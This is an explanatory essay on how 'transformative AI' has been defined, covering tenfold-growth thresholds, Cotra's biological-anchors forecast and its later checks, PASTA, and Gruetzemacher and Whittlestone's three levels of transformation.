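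The growth-rate reading excludes the computer revolution. World growth rose from about 1.8% a year in 1900–1940 to 4.9% in 1950–1970, then slowed to 3.4% in 1970–2000, as computers spread through offices and homes. Roodman's doubling implies about 3.7% for 2000–2019. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

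The answer is less certain if the measure is way of life. People in poor countries saw enormous changes after 1940, including much longer lives, but these were mostly late effects of industrialisation, as medicine, factories and modern farming reached them. In countries that were already rich, someone from 1940 would find the telephones astonishing but would recognise the wage labour, cities, schools and electric light. Someone from 1760 would recognise much less. On balance the computer age doesn't qualify by this measure either, though a person who spends most of the day looking at a screen could reasonably disagree.

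A permanence criterion does not exclude computers, since hardly anyone expects the world to give them up. A forecaster who wants "transformative" to mean something computers have not already achieved therefore has to define it by the growth rate or by changes in way of life, and only the growth rate is quantified.

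## Defining transformative AI by tenfold economic growth

Cotra quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution. Her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", provided that people use it wherever it would be profitable. By the end of 2020, this seemed to be the standard definition, according to Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, which argues against relying on it.

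### The arithmetic

Cotra told Filan that the world economy, which doubles about every 25 years, would double every 2.5 years. That would raise annual growth from 2.8% to 32%, which is slightly more than a tenfold increase because of compounding. A growth rate exactly ten times as high, 28%, would double the economy in 2.8 years.

Cotra's report put current growth at 2–3% a year and required transformative AI to raise it to 20–30%. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* quotes the report's claim that if such AI arrives in year *Y*, the world economy more than doubles by year *Y* + 4. Four years is about right for 20% growth, since 1.2^4 is 2.07. The two ends of the range diverge quickly, because after ten years the economy would be about 6 times its starting size at 20% growth and about 14 times at 30%.

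The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated that world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson found two tenfold increases. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Simply extending that pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades.

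But the ratio depends heavily on which dates one compares. Growth rose thirtyfold from Cotra's 0.1% to today's 3%, and another thirtyfold rise would take it to 90% a year. Ten is a sensible round number, but there is no particular historical reason to choose it.

Davidson (2021) calls growth of 30% a year "explosive" in the plain-language summary *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. At that pace, electrifying British and American factories and homes would have taken seven years instead of the 70 from 1880 to 1950. The 30% threshold is fixed, while Cotra's is relative to the previous growth rate. Davidson puts at least a 25% probability on the economy doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100, which is growth of 1.4% a year. If software then raised growth tenfold, to 14%, it would meet Cotra's threshold but reach less than half of Davidson's.

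Davidson took up the question because of Cotra's definition. If economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, those would also be strong reasons to rule out transformative AI this century, however capable AI became. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90% confident that average growth in income per person would stay below 5%. But nobody had asked them about explosive growth, shown them data from before 1900 or mentioned AI.

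### Why growth might speed up so much

Today, extra machines have limited use without people to operate them. In Davidson's example, once the world had ten billion excellent laptops, another billion would make little difference. If AI could do anything a person can do with a laptop, the shortage of users would disappear.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, works out how fast an economy of this kind would grow. Robots make everything, including more robots. If each produces *A* robots' worth of goods a year, the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output, and a fraction *d* of the robots wear out each year, then

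growth rate = *sA* − *d*.

With made-up values of 1.2 for *A*, 30% for *s* and 6% for *d*, the economy grows at 30% a year without any new inventions. If the robots also improve, *A* rises and so does the growth rate. Trammell thinks that *A* could become enormous, but only with enough natural resources, and cites the octopus, which can produce 250,000 offspring in a year.

Research could add another feedback loop, similar to the one between people and ideas in Roodman's model. According to Davidson, the older loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI could restore the loop, because new ideas would lead to better chips and software and the money to buy more computers, which would allow more AI researchers to run.

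Davidson cites some evidence for the older loop: five regions that had been isolated from one another ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. Five regions is a small sample, though. Most papers on long-run growth also explain the Industrial Revolution by a one-off change in how people produced things, which gives less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again.

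Even with automated researchers, growth accelerates only if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest case, in which better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Suppose every doubling in the quality of algorithms doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling requires 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes 0.7 times as long, and progress accelerates. If it requires four times as much research, it takes twice as long, and progress slows down. This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, which is false if some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

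Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, whereas automating research might not. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the two effects. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years, which means that growth in the model rises to infinity, something no real economy can do.

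### Weak links and other limits

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that automating intelligence could well accelerate growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. The standard example of a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however well everything else worked. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

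A simple formula shows how weak links work. Let output *Y* depend on software *S* and everything else *X* as

1/*Y* = *a*/*S* + (1 − *a*)/*X*,

where *S* and *X* both start at 1, and *a* is software's initial share of the economy. If *a* is 2%, unlimited software removes the first term and raises output by only about 2%. If AI could do half of all tasks in unlimited amounts, output would double, and if it could do 90% of them, output would rise tenfold. Growth therefore depends on how quickly the remaining tasks disappear. To produce 30% growth in this way, the share of tasks that AI cannot do would have to shrink by 23% every year.

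Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use past automation to estimate how fast this might happen. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to quickly improving machines. About half of past economic growth came from automation, according to a summary of their work in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

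Jones and Tonetti's projections are far below Cotra's threshold. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they project that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. In a reply to their paper, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

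Despite the gap between these numbers, the two sides disagree mainly about the speed of automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an earlier version of the essay, Jones (2026) writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The historical record favours Jones, but it would be a poor guide to a period in which AI did much of the engineering, because until recently machines took over tasks only as quickly as human engineers could redesign them.

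Some essential tasks might resist automation. The economist Pascual Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the supply of that task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work could contain such tasks, since machines often struggle with movements that people find easy. If computing power is limited, people may keep this work because automating it costs too much. If computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if at least one essential task could not be automated with any amount of computing, which is a strong assumption about work that human bodies already do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different bottleneck, the cost of having people check what the machines have done.

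Regulation is harder to model. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, accounts for tasks that depend on one another and for resources in fixed supply, but not for laws that could reserve the work of lawyers or judges for humans. Trammell expects that some jurisdiction would eventually let machines do every job, though slow adoption and internationally coordinated rules might hold growth back for two or three decades.

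Davidson considers physical limits one of the strongest objections. Companies may be unable to mine and transport raw materials any faster, and some experiments take a long time. Growth of 30% a year could not continue for long, because it would make the economy about 700 times larger in 25 years and 250 billion times larger in a century. But a few years of it would be enough to meet Cotra's definition.

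Several studies of very advanced AI predict exceptionally fast growth that is still too slow to meet this definition. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* cites a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh in which a fully automated economy settles at about 18% a year. RAND compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them completely, and finds that the second adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. An economy growing at 30% a year would gain that much in little more than a year.

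| Growth rate | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | The world economy now, by Cotra's estimate | 25 years | 1.3 times |
| 13% | The fastest weak-links scenario, in 2040 | 5.7 years | 3.4 times |
| 18% | Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy | 4.2 years | 5.2 times |
| 20% | The bottom of Cotra's range | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | Davidson's explosive growth | 2.6 years | 14 times |
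| 32% | Doubling ten times as often as now | 2.5 years | 16 times |

Nobody has a reliable way to combine these arguments into a probability. In 2021, Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, with an unstable central estimate of about 25%. Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, but he sees a 50% chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. That 50% includes a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human company, permanently holds growth below that level.

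### Transformation at 1% a year

The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution also described a future that the growth definition excludes. In it, world growth falls to 1% a year for 150 years, so the economy becomes about 4.4 times larger, a smaller increase than between 1950 and 2000. Meanwhile, AI gradually takes over running society, and people's values drift or become fixed in ways nobody can undo. These changes are much of what worries people about transformative AI, and they might matter just as much if they happened slowly.

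The critic expected defenders to answer that tenfold growth was only a rough guide, but thought people often treated it as more than that. Cotra's report had described the growth definition as the one that "best captures what we ultimately care about as philanthropists". Karnofsky's reply was close to the one the critic expected. He agreed that the concept was vague, but said he liked Cotra's definition and pointed out that a footnote to it addresses the possibility that AI could be transformative without making GDP grow as described.

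This answers the counterexample, but if AI can be transformative without tenfold growth, then growth of 30% a year is only one sign of a transition. Someone has to judge the slower cases without a numerical threshold. The 30% threshold also seems to have had little influence on Cotra's forecast. In a guide to the report, Epoch AI suspects that the report's comparisons with the human brain would have been the same under a somewhat different definition.

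Kokotajlo objects that growth may accelerate years before or after the date that matters most to someone trying to reduce the risks of AI. That date is the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce those risks. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies have to build factories and test products. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could advise a political faction long before then.

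Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo concedes that the analogy is far from perfect, but it does show that control of much of the world can change hands while economic growth is still ordinary. Jones reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

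### How GDP can miss the change

Even if growth were the right thing to look for, GDP might not show it. Statisticians measure growth by what people spend, so they have trouble with new products, particularly free ones. One remedy is a measure called GDP-B, for which researchers ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product such as a search engine. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of free goods but leave a deeper problem unsolved.

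Real growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing, weighted by its share of spending:

growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the amount of food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances increase by 1% a year. Once people spend half their money on music, growth is down to 3%, and it keeps falling towards 1% as that share rises. Everyone has as much food as before and music as well, yet the economy appears to be slowing down. Banning string quartets would bring growth back to 5%.

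AI could have this effect on a much larger scale. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but this adds almost nothing to growth, because people spend their money on new books instead. If AI made one product after another free and unlimited, people would keep moving their spending to whatever was still scarce. Trammell constructs a model economy in which the supply of every good eventually becomes infinite while measured growth never changes.

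The example depends on what people want. If they spent their extra income on more of the things that robots can multiply quickly, measured growth would explode too. Trammell also allows that GDP growth might be a fairly good guide to how fast the world *feels* like it is changing, if people's spending roughly follows their attention. So the string quartet example better supports the claim that slow growth doesn't prove little has changed than the claim that growth shouldn't be used at all.

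### Errors in both directions

The threshold's most serious mistakes are omissions. It leaves out AI that changes society slowly, AI that gives a small group lasting control before the economy responds, and AI whose main products become too cheap to add much to measured growth. It also leaves out growth of 13% or 18% a year, which would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. The historian Ian Morris, cited in Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, observes that even another century of growth at 3.5% a year would transform the economy. It would make the world about 31 times richer. A definition that included every such change would include ordinary progress, so any threshold has to omit some of them.

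A tenfold definition could also count changes that are too small. If a long slump had reduced growth to 0.5% a year, software that restored it to 5% would have caused a tenfold acceleration, but the result would look much like the 1950s and 1960s. A fixed threshold of 30% annual growth avoids this problem. But it would still include an economy in which robots mostly built more robots and data centres, so that output soared for several years while most people lived much as they had before.

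A growth projection that doesn't model AI can also be mistaken for a forecast of transformative AI. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* applies Cotra's definition to Roodman's projection of world output and arrives at a date of 2037, because output doubles between about 2037 and 2040. The post warns against taking this seriously. Roodman's equation contains only output and its past growth, while Cotra's definition requires software to *cause* the acceleration, which GDP figures alone cannot establish.

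Sustained growth of 30% a year that clearly came from AI would be very strong evidence of a transition on the scale Karnofsky described, but the absence of such growth would be much weaker evidence that none was under way.

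## The "transformative model" in forecasts based on computing power

People can use a growth threshold to recognise transformative AI in economic statistics, but it gives forecasters nothing to measure beforehand. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore estimated when an AI developer could afford the computing power to train a particular kind of model, rather than forecasting the impact directly.

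Extrapolating directly from AI's abilities over the past twenty years is difficult because, as Cotra told Filan, people can't agree on how to measure them. Some had told her that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was a thousand years from automating the rest. Others said that it had already solved vision, hearing and language, so only a few years of work remained. Computing power at least has a unit, the floating point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

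### From an impact to a price

Cotra's reasoning has four steps:

1. Replace "AI that transforms the world" with a **transformative model**. This is a single trained model that would cause a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution if people ran many copies of it wherever that was profitable.
2. Picture the model as Cotra's "virtual human", software that can stand in for a remote worker.
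3. Compare this worker with the human brain, and work out how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.
4. Find the year in which a developer could afford that much computation.

Cotra didn't expect anyone to build exactly the remote worker in step 2. She thought a transformative model could lack some human abilities, could be superhuman at some things and might be somewhat less capable than a person overall. But she doubted that a model far below human level in many respects would have been transformative in 2020.

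For step 3 she used a colleague's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. Cotra lowered this estimate about tenfold because a transformative model would not need to do everything a brain does. She then raised it about a hundredfold because engineers usually do worse than evolution. Eyes, for example, are smaller than cameras, take less energy to make and see more detail. This gave her an estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second to run a transformative model.

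Training such a model costs far more than running it. The report's formula amounts to

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*,

where *F* is the FLOP the model uses for each second of experience, *H* is the length of one training example in seconds, and *N* is the number of examples. Larger models need more examples. By Cotra's estimate, doubling a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) multiplies *N* by about 1.7.

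The hardest quantity to estimate was *H*, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, one that plays StarCraft may get it only when the game ends ten minutes later, and one that learned to run research projects might not get it for years. Since a year contains about 30 million seconds, training on year-long examples takes about 30 million times as much computation as training on one-second examples. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

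The fourth step combines three trends. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Cotra also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks lasting days to months would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

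The "biological anchors" are six guesses about how much computation training would take, which Cotra weighted by plausibility. Three of them use the formula above with short, medium or long horizons, and centre on values from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Together they get 65% of the weight. An anchor based on all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared gets 10% (about 10^41 FLOP). One based on a single human childhood and youth gets 5% (10^28), and one that gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes gets 10% (10^33). The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Combined with the price trends, these estimates gave a 10% chance of an affordable transformative model by 2031, a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and a 78% chance by 2100. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced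 the work, that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

### The counterfactual in the first step

In step 1, Cotra supposes, but does not predict, that people will run copies of the model wherever that is profitable. Similarly, engineers rate a power station by how much electricity it could generate at full output, even if its owner never switches it on.

The supposition sets aside slow adoption, regulation, and the choices of developers and customers, all of which can keep a capable model from changing the world. A model kept in a laboratory could therefore be transformative in Cotra's sense, though not in Karnofsky's.

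The assumption that many copies exist is more plausible than it sounds, because a developer with enough hardware to train the model could also run many copies of it. If a developer spent a year training a model with 10^34 FLOP, its computers would have to perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP per second. After training, the same computers could run some 30 billion copies of a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second. It remains uncertain whether people would let the copies work and how fast they would find uses for them.

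"Profitable" is also ambiguous. Selling AI legal advice might be very profitable in an unregulated market but ruinous in a country that fines companies for it. If Cotra meant profitable under existing law, regulation would still partly affect whether a model counts as transformative. The broader reading, which sets legal limits aside, fits the report's purpose better, because she wanted to estimate when the technology would be within reach.

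Regulation could also act earlier, by stopping the training. Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research. One reader of her later work objected that it is especially important for a method based on computing power to account for this possibility, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and governments can easily find them. If regulation delayed AI by twenty years, a forecast that left it out would miss one of the largest influences on the date.

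### One model or many

Cotra assumed a single model because it made the calculation possible, though she accepted that several specialised models might transform the world first. Karnofsky thought this likely enough to make the forecast too cautious. He expected companies to build many AI systems for different real-world tasks. He thought people might eventually combine these systems to do something as hard as automating science, without one extremely expensive training run. Weaker systems could also earn money to fund larger ones or help engineers design cheaper chips.

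Epoch AI describes the date for a single large model as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI, because training one giant model by brute force is only one way to get there, and any quicker way would bring the date forward. The bound holds only if the brute-force method works and somebody uses it.

### Affordable or actually built

A developer that can pay for the computation still needs researchers, suitable data and a way for the model to practise. To learn how to run a company by trial and error, a model would need a huge number of companies to run, or a very good imitation of them. Extra computing power won't help if nobody can set up that practice. Karnofsky considered this one of the main ways the forecast could be too early.

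Training also takes time. Filan pointed out to Cotra that 10^30 FLOP would take about 300 years on a computer that performs 10^20 FLOP per second. Cotra replied that much of the work can be done in parallel. For example, a model can train on 100,000 examples at a time and get through 100 million in 1,000 rounds. She thought this would probably work for the anchors that required less compute but was less sure about those that needed very long examples.

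Cotra also treated the absence of a transformative model as evidence about its cost. She reasoned that if one had cost only $1 million to train in 2020, somebody would almost certainly have trained it already, though she was undecided about a cost of $30 billion. She therefore gave less weight to the lowest estimates of the computation required. This is sensible if developers know which model to train and how, but a company in 2020 could have had $1 million without knowing either, or that the money was enough.

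In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky defended the report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky by separating its estimates of computation from an overall judgement about dates. He argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions about how people would develop transformative AI that the report explicitly did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses he had heard about but still found the method useful for setting limits. That use is fair, although the date when enough computation becomes affordable is not a strict limit in either direction. Other methods could bring transformative AI earlier, and missing data or a ban could delay it. Cotra thought the model probably gave too high a chance for the next few years and too low a chance for dates more than fifty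 years away.

### A baseline that moves

Cotra told Filan that a transformative model is one that, if "dropped into the world today", would make the economy double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. The model's effect therefore depends on the world it enters, which will already contain weaker AI by the time anyone can afford to train the model.

The more widely weaker AI is already used, the less a new model adds to output. Suppose a model can do 60% of all the tasks in an economy in unlimited amounts, and people need every task in fixed proportions. If no earlier AI is in use, the remaining 40% of tasks limit output to 2.5 times its old level (1/0.4), a gain of 150%. Now suppose that earlier systems already do 50% of the tasks, all of which the new model can do too. Output has already doubled, so the new model can raise it only from 2 to 2.5 times the original level, a gain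 of 25%.

Cotra expected weaker AI to spread. In her 2020 report, she wrote that models trained on short tasks, with methods much like those of the time, could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it far more efficient. Her examples include customer service, routine programming, booking appointments, copy-editing and factory jobs that need nimble hands. A developer could automate customer service by training a model on ordinary text, then on transcripts of real calls, and then improving it with customer ratings.

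One way to handle the moving baseline is to judge every model against the world of 2020, much as Karnofsky's jobs test fixes the list of tasks at 2016. But a model that passes in 2050 might change very little, because earlier models had already brought about the transition.

If each model is instead judged against the world it actually enters, a transition can be missed. If 24 successive models each raised output by 10%, output would become almost ten times larger, yet no single model would look transformative. Cotra's definition of transformative AI avoids this problem because it covers a collection of programs. The problem arises only when a single model is used to represent the collection.

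Weaker AI might also speed up a later model's effects, because companies that had already reorganised around AI could install a better version quickly. This would shorten the delay that the first step leaves out, but the later model still would not add the gains that earlier models had already made.

### The lower bar of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, beginning with "a more specific and somewhat lower bar" for transformative AI.

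In 2020 she imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. AI would automate science, the number of scientists would in effect explode, and technology would advance ever faster. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. This model would speed up AI research many times over, and the better AI it produced would then automate science.

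Automating AI research alone should take a smaller model than automating every field. AI research also suits short training examples, since a computer can often check quickly whether code works. Cotra had previously thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability might take very long examples. She now expected the ability to come later, with help from AI that lacked it.

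Some of her other reasons were unrelated to the bar for a transformative model: deep learning had not stalled, progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations, and computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. But at the rates of progress in her model, a tenfold error in price moves the date by only about two years, because the amount of computing that developers can effectively buy grows so quickly.

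Cotra still defined transformative AI by a transition as large as the industrial revolution, but she changed her view of the least capable model that could set one off. That view is a belief about cause and effect, and it could turn out to be wrong. The change also applied the label "transformative" to an earlier model, which brings the forecast date forward even if the world changes exactly when she had previously expected.

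For example, suppose AI that can automate AI research arrives in 2038, and human researchers without help would then need until 2048 to develop AI that can automate science. The tenfold acceleration Cotra imagined would bring that forward to 2039. Her date for transformative AI would move ten years, from 2048 to 2038. Nine of those years would be a real change in when AI could automate science, and one would come from applying the label "transformative" to the earlier AI. With only a twofold acceleration, AI that can automate science would arrive in 2043, so each effect would account for five years.

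The size of the acceleration is disputed. One reader replied to Cotra that AI research depends heavily on large experiments, which would run only as fast as the computers allowed even if no people were involved. METR estimated that in October 2026 AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. That is much closer to the twofold case, though AI might speed research up far more once it can do nearly all of it. So the 2022 revision was at least partly a new forecast, but how much of it was a change of label depends on how much full automation would speed up research, which nobody has yet measured.

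### PASTA

Between Cotra's two forecasts, Karnofsky proposed a milestone called PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It means AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wrote of "systems", so PASTA does not have to be a single model. Unlike his 2016 research test, it doesn't require any resulting technology to drive a transition, so people could in principle identify PASTA before it had changed anything outside the laboratory.

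| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | What must follow before a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative model (2020) | Most of what remote workers do, with some gaps | People use copies throughout the economy |
| PASTA (2021) | All the human work needed to speed up science and technology | AI makes discoveries, and people put them to use |
| Cotra's lower bar (2022) | Most machine-learning research and engineering | AI helps build better AI, which makes discoveries, and people put them to use |

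The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution objected that PASTA's definition sets no minimum speed-up, so a 5% increase would satisfy it as well as a 100-fold one. Automation might also come gradually. Computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that would have taken up most of an earlier scientist's time, and science could go from 90% to 99% automated over many years while the economy grew at its usual rate.

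Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science advance dramatically faster than ever before. He believed this because of the feedback between better technology and more automated researchers, though he said it was neither self-evident nor tightly proven.

The critic is right about the definition, since the speed-up is a separate prediction, but the gradual scenario is a less convincing reason to expect ordinary growth. The work left to people limits the speed-up, so going from 90% to 99% automated raises the limit from ten times to a hundred. Spread over thirty years, that tenfold increase is about 8% a year. Scientific progress could fall well short of the limit, for instance because experiments take time or ideas become harder to find, but the last few per cent of automation raise the limit far more than the first few.

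### What the forecast got right and wrong

By 2026, several of Cotra's inputs could be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. She also correctly expected AI to keep improving as developers used more computing power.

Cotra's large mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012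 program had become easy. She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on the other main ones.

The forecast depends heavily on the annual growth of effective computing power, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's model assumed 3.6-fold growth each year, while the actual rate was 10.7-fold. Growing by a factor of 10^12 takes about 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second. John Crox, who reviewed the forecasts in 2025, put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's extended version of the model, in which AI speeds up its own development. This moved Davidson's median forecast from 2043 to 2030.

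The anchors mattered less than critics had expected. Astral Codex Ten argues that the shortest horizon was too short, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that the longest was probably too long, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. But these errors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the human-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date.

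A critic of this defence replied that an average can hide bad estimates. According to the report, the evolution anchor consists mostly of computation in the nervous systems of tiny worms, which has little obvious connection with how humans became intelligent. The critic also credited Yudkowsky with foreseeing that new techniques would upset the trend, citing models that improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that this technique changed the pace of progress, but considers the change too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

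The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. Astral Codex Ten finds it plausible because it agrees with what many other forecasters now expect, but their agreement can't confirm it. The check on Cotra's inputs is much firmer, because spending, prices and algorithms have a measured record. Her first step, which used a remote worker as a stand-in for a transformative model, can't yet be checked because no one has seen a model cause a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

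Astral Codex Ten also treats the report throughout as a forecast of AGI, and the change of term makes no difference to its calculations. This fits Epoch AI's suspicion that the anchors did not depend much on the definition. Most of the arithmetic concerns the cost of training something about as capable as a brain, and would work equally well for AGI, a virtual remote worker or PASTA. The definition matters more when it changes what work the model must do. In 2022, Cotra set a lower bar, which reduced both the model size and the length of the training examples she thought necessary.

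## Narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative AI

In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed sorting the effects of AI by size and naming each size, because writers were using "transformative AI" for very different changes. Some meant a change like the one electricity brought, others meant a new industrial revolution, and business consultants often meant what AI was already doing to companies. Two people could therefore agree that transformative AI was ten years away while expecting very different futures.

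The 2019 draft had two levels, "transformative" and "radically transformative". A 2021 revision added "narrowly transformative" below them. The journal *Futures* published the paper in 2022 as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Four earlier definitions

In the revision, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare four definitions that were already in circulation.

| Definition | What counts | Must the change happen? | How large a change? |
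|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2016) | AI that precipitates a transition | Yes | At least the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Dafoe (2018) | Advanced AI that could change "welfare, wealth or power" | No | "Radical" |
| Horowitz (2018) | AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence | No | Any or none |
| Zhang and Dafoe (2019) | Advanced AI whose long-term effects may match the industrial revolution | No | The industrial revolution |

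A system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. The language models of 2026 write code, translate and prove theorems, but they don't greatly outperform people at virtually everything, so they meet Horowitz's definition whatever effect they have. If a developer built a superintelligence and locked it in a vault, it would meet both definitions Dafoe worked on, because it *could* change the world. It would fail Karnofsky's until it actually changed the world. It would also fail Horowitz's because it would be too capable, so a system can stop being transformative under that definition as it improves.

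Dafoe's definition requires a radical change in only one of its three quantities. AI that moved most of the world's wealth to a few people would qualify even if total output never changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that the wording is circular, since "radical" doesn't specify how big a "transformative" change is.

Their 2019 draft listed Gruetzemacher's own definition instead of Horowitz's. He defined it as AI that could replace people in a large portion of economically useful work, for example 50%. This definition is close to Karnofsky's jobs test, and they conceded that it gave only a lower bound on the size of the change.

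### The three levels

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grade changes on three dimensions. A change is **practically irreversible** if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Their mildest example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878. Many people think its layout is poor, and any office could in theory switch, but almost nobody will because so many typists have learned it. **Breadth** is how much of life and society a change affects. **Extremity** is how large the change is. The most extreme changes cause a sharp break in measures of human progress, such as life expectancy and income.

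Every level requires practical irreversibility. Breadth separates the lowest level from the middle one, and extremity separates the middle from the highest.

| Level | What changes for good | Historical analogue | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One important domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Swarms of military drones |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Learning algorithms in nearly every industry |
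| Radically transformative | The same, with extreme effects on human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people |

The middle level is called simply "transformative AI", although it is much weaker than what Open Philanthropy meant by the term. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that neither electricity nor the internet changed the nature of civilisation as farming did, or affected measures of well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. Only their highest level, radically transformative AI, matches Karnofsky's standard.

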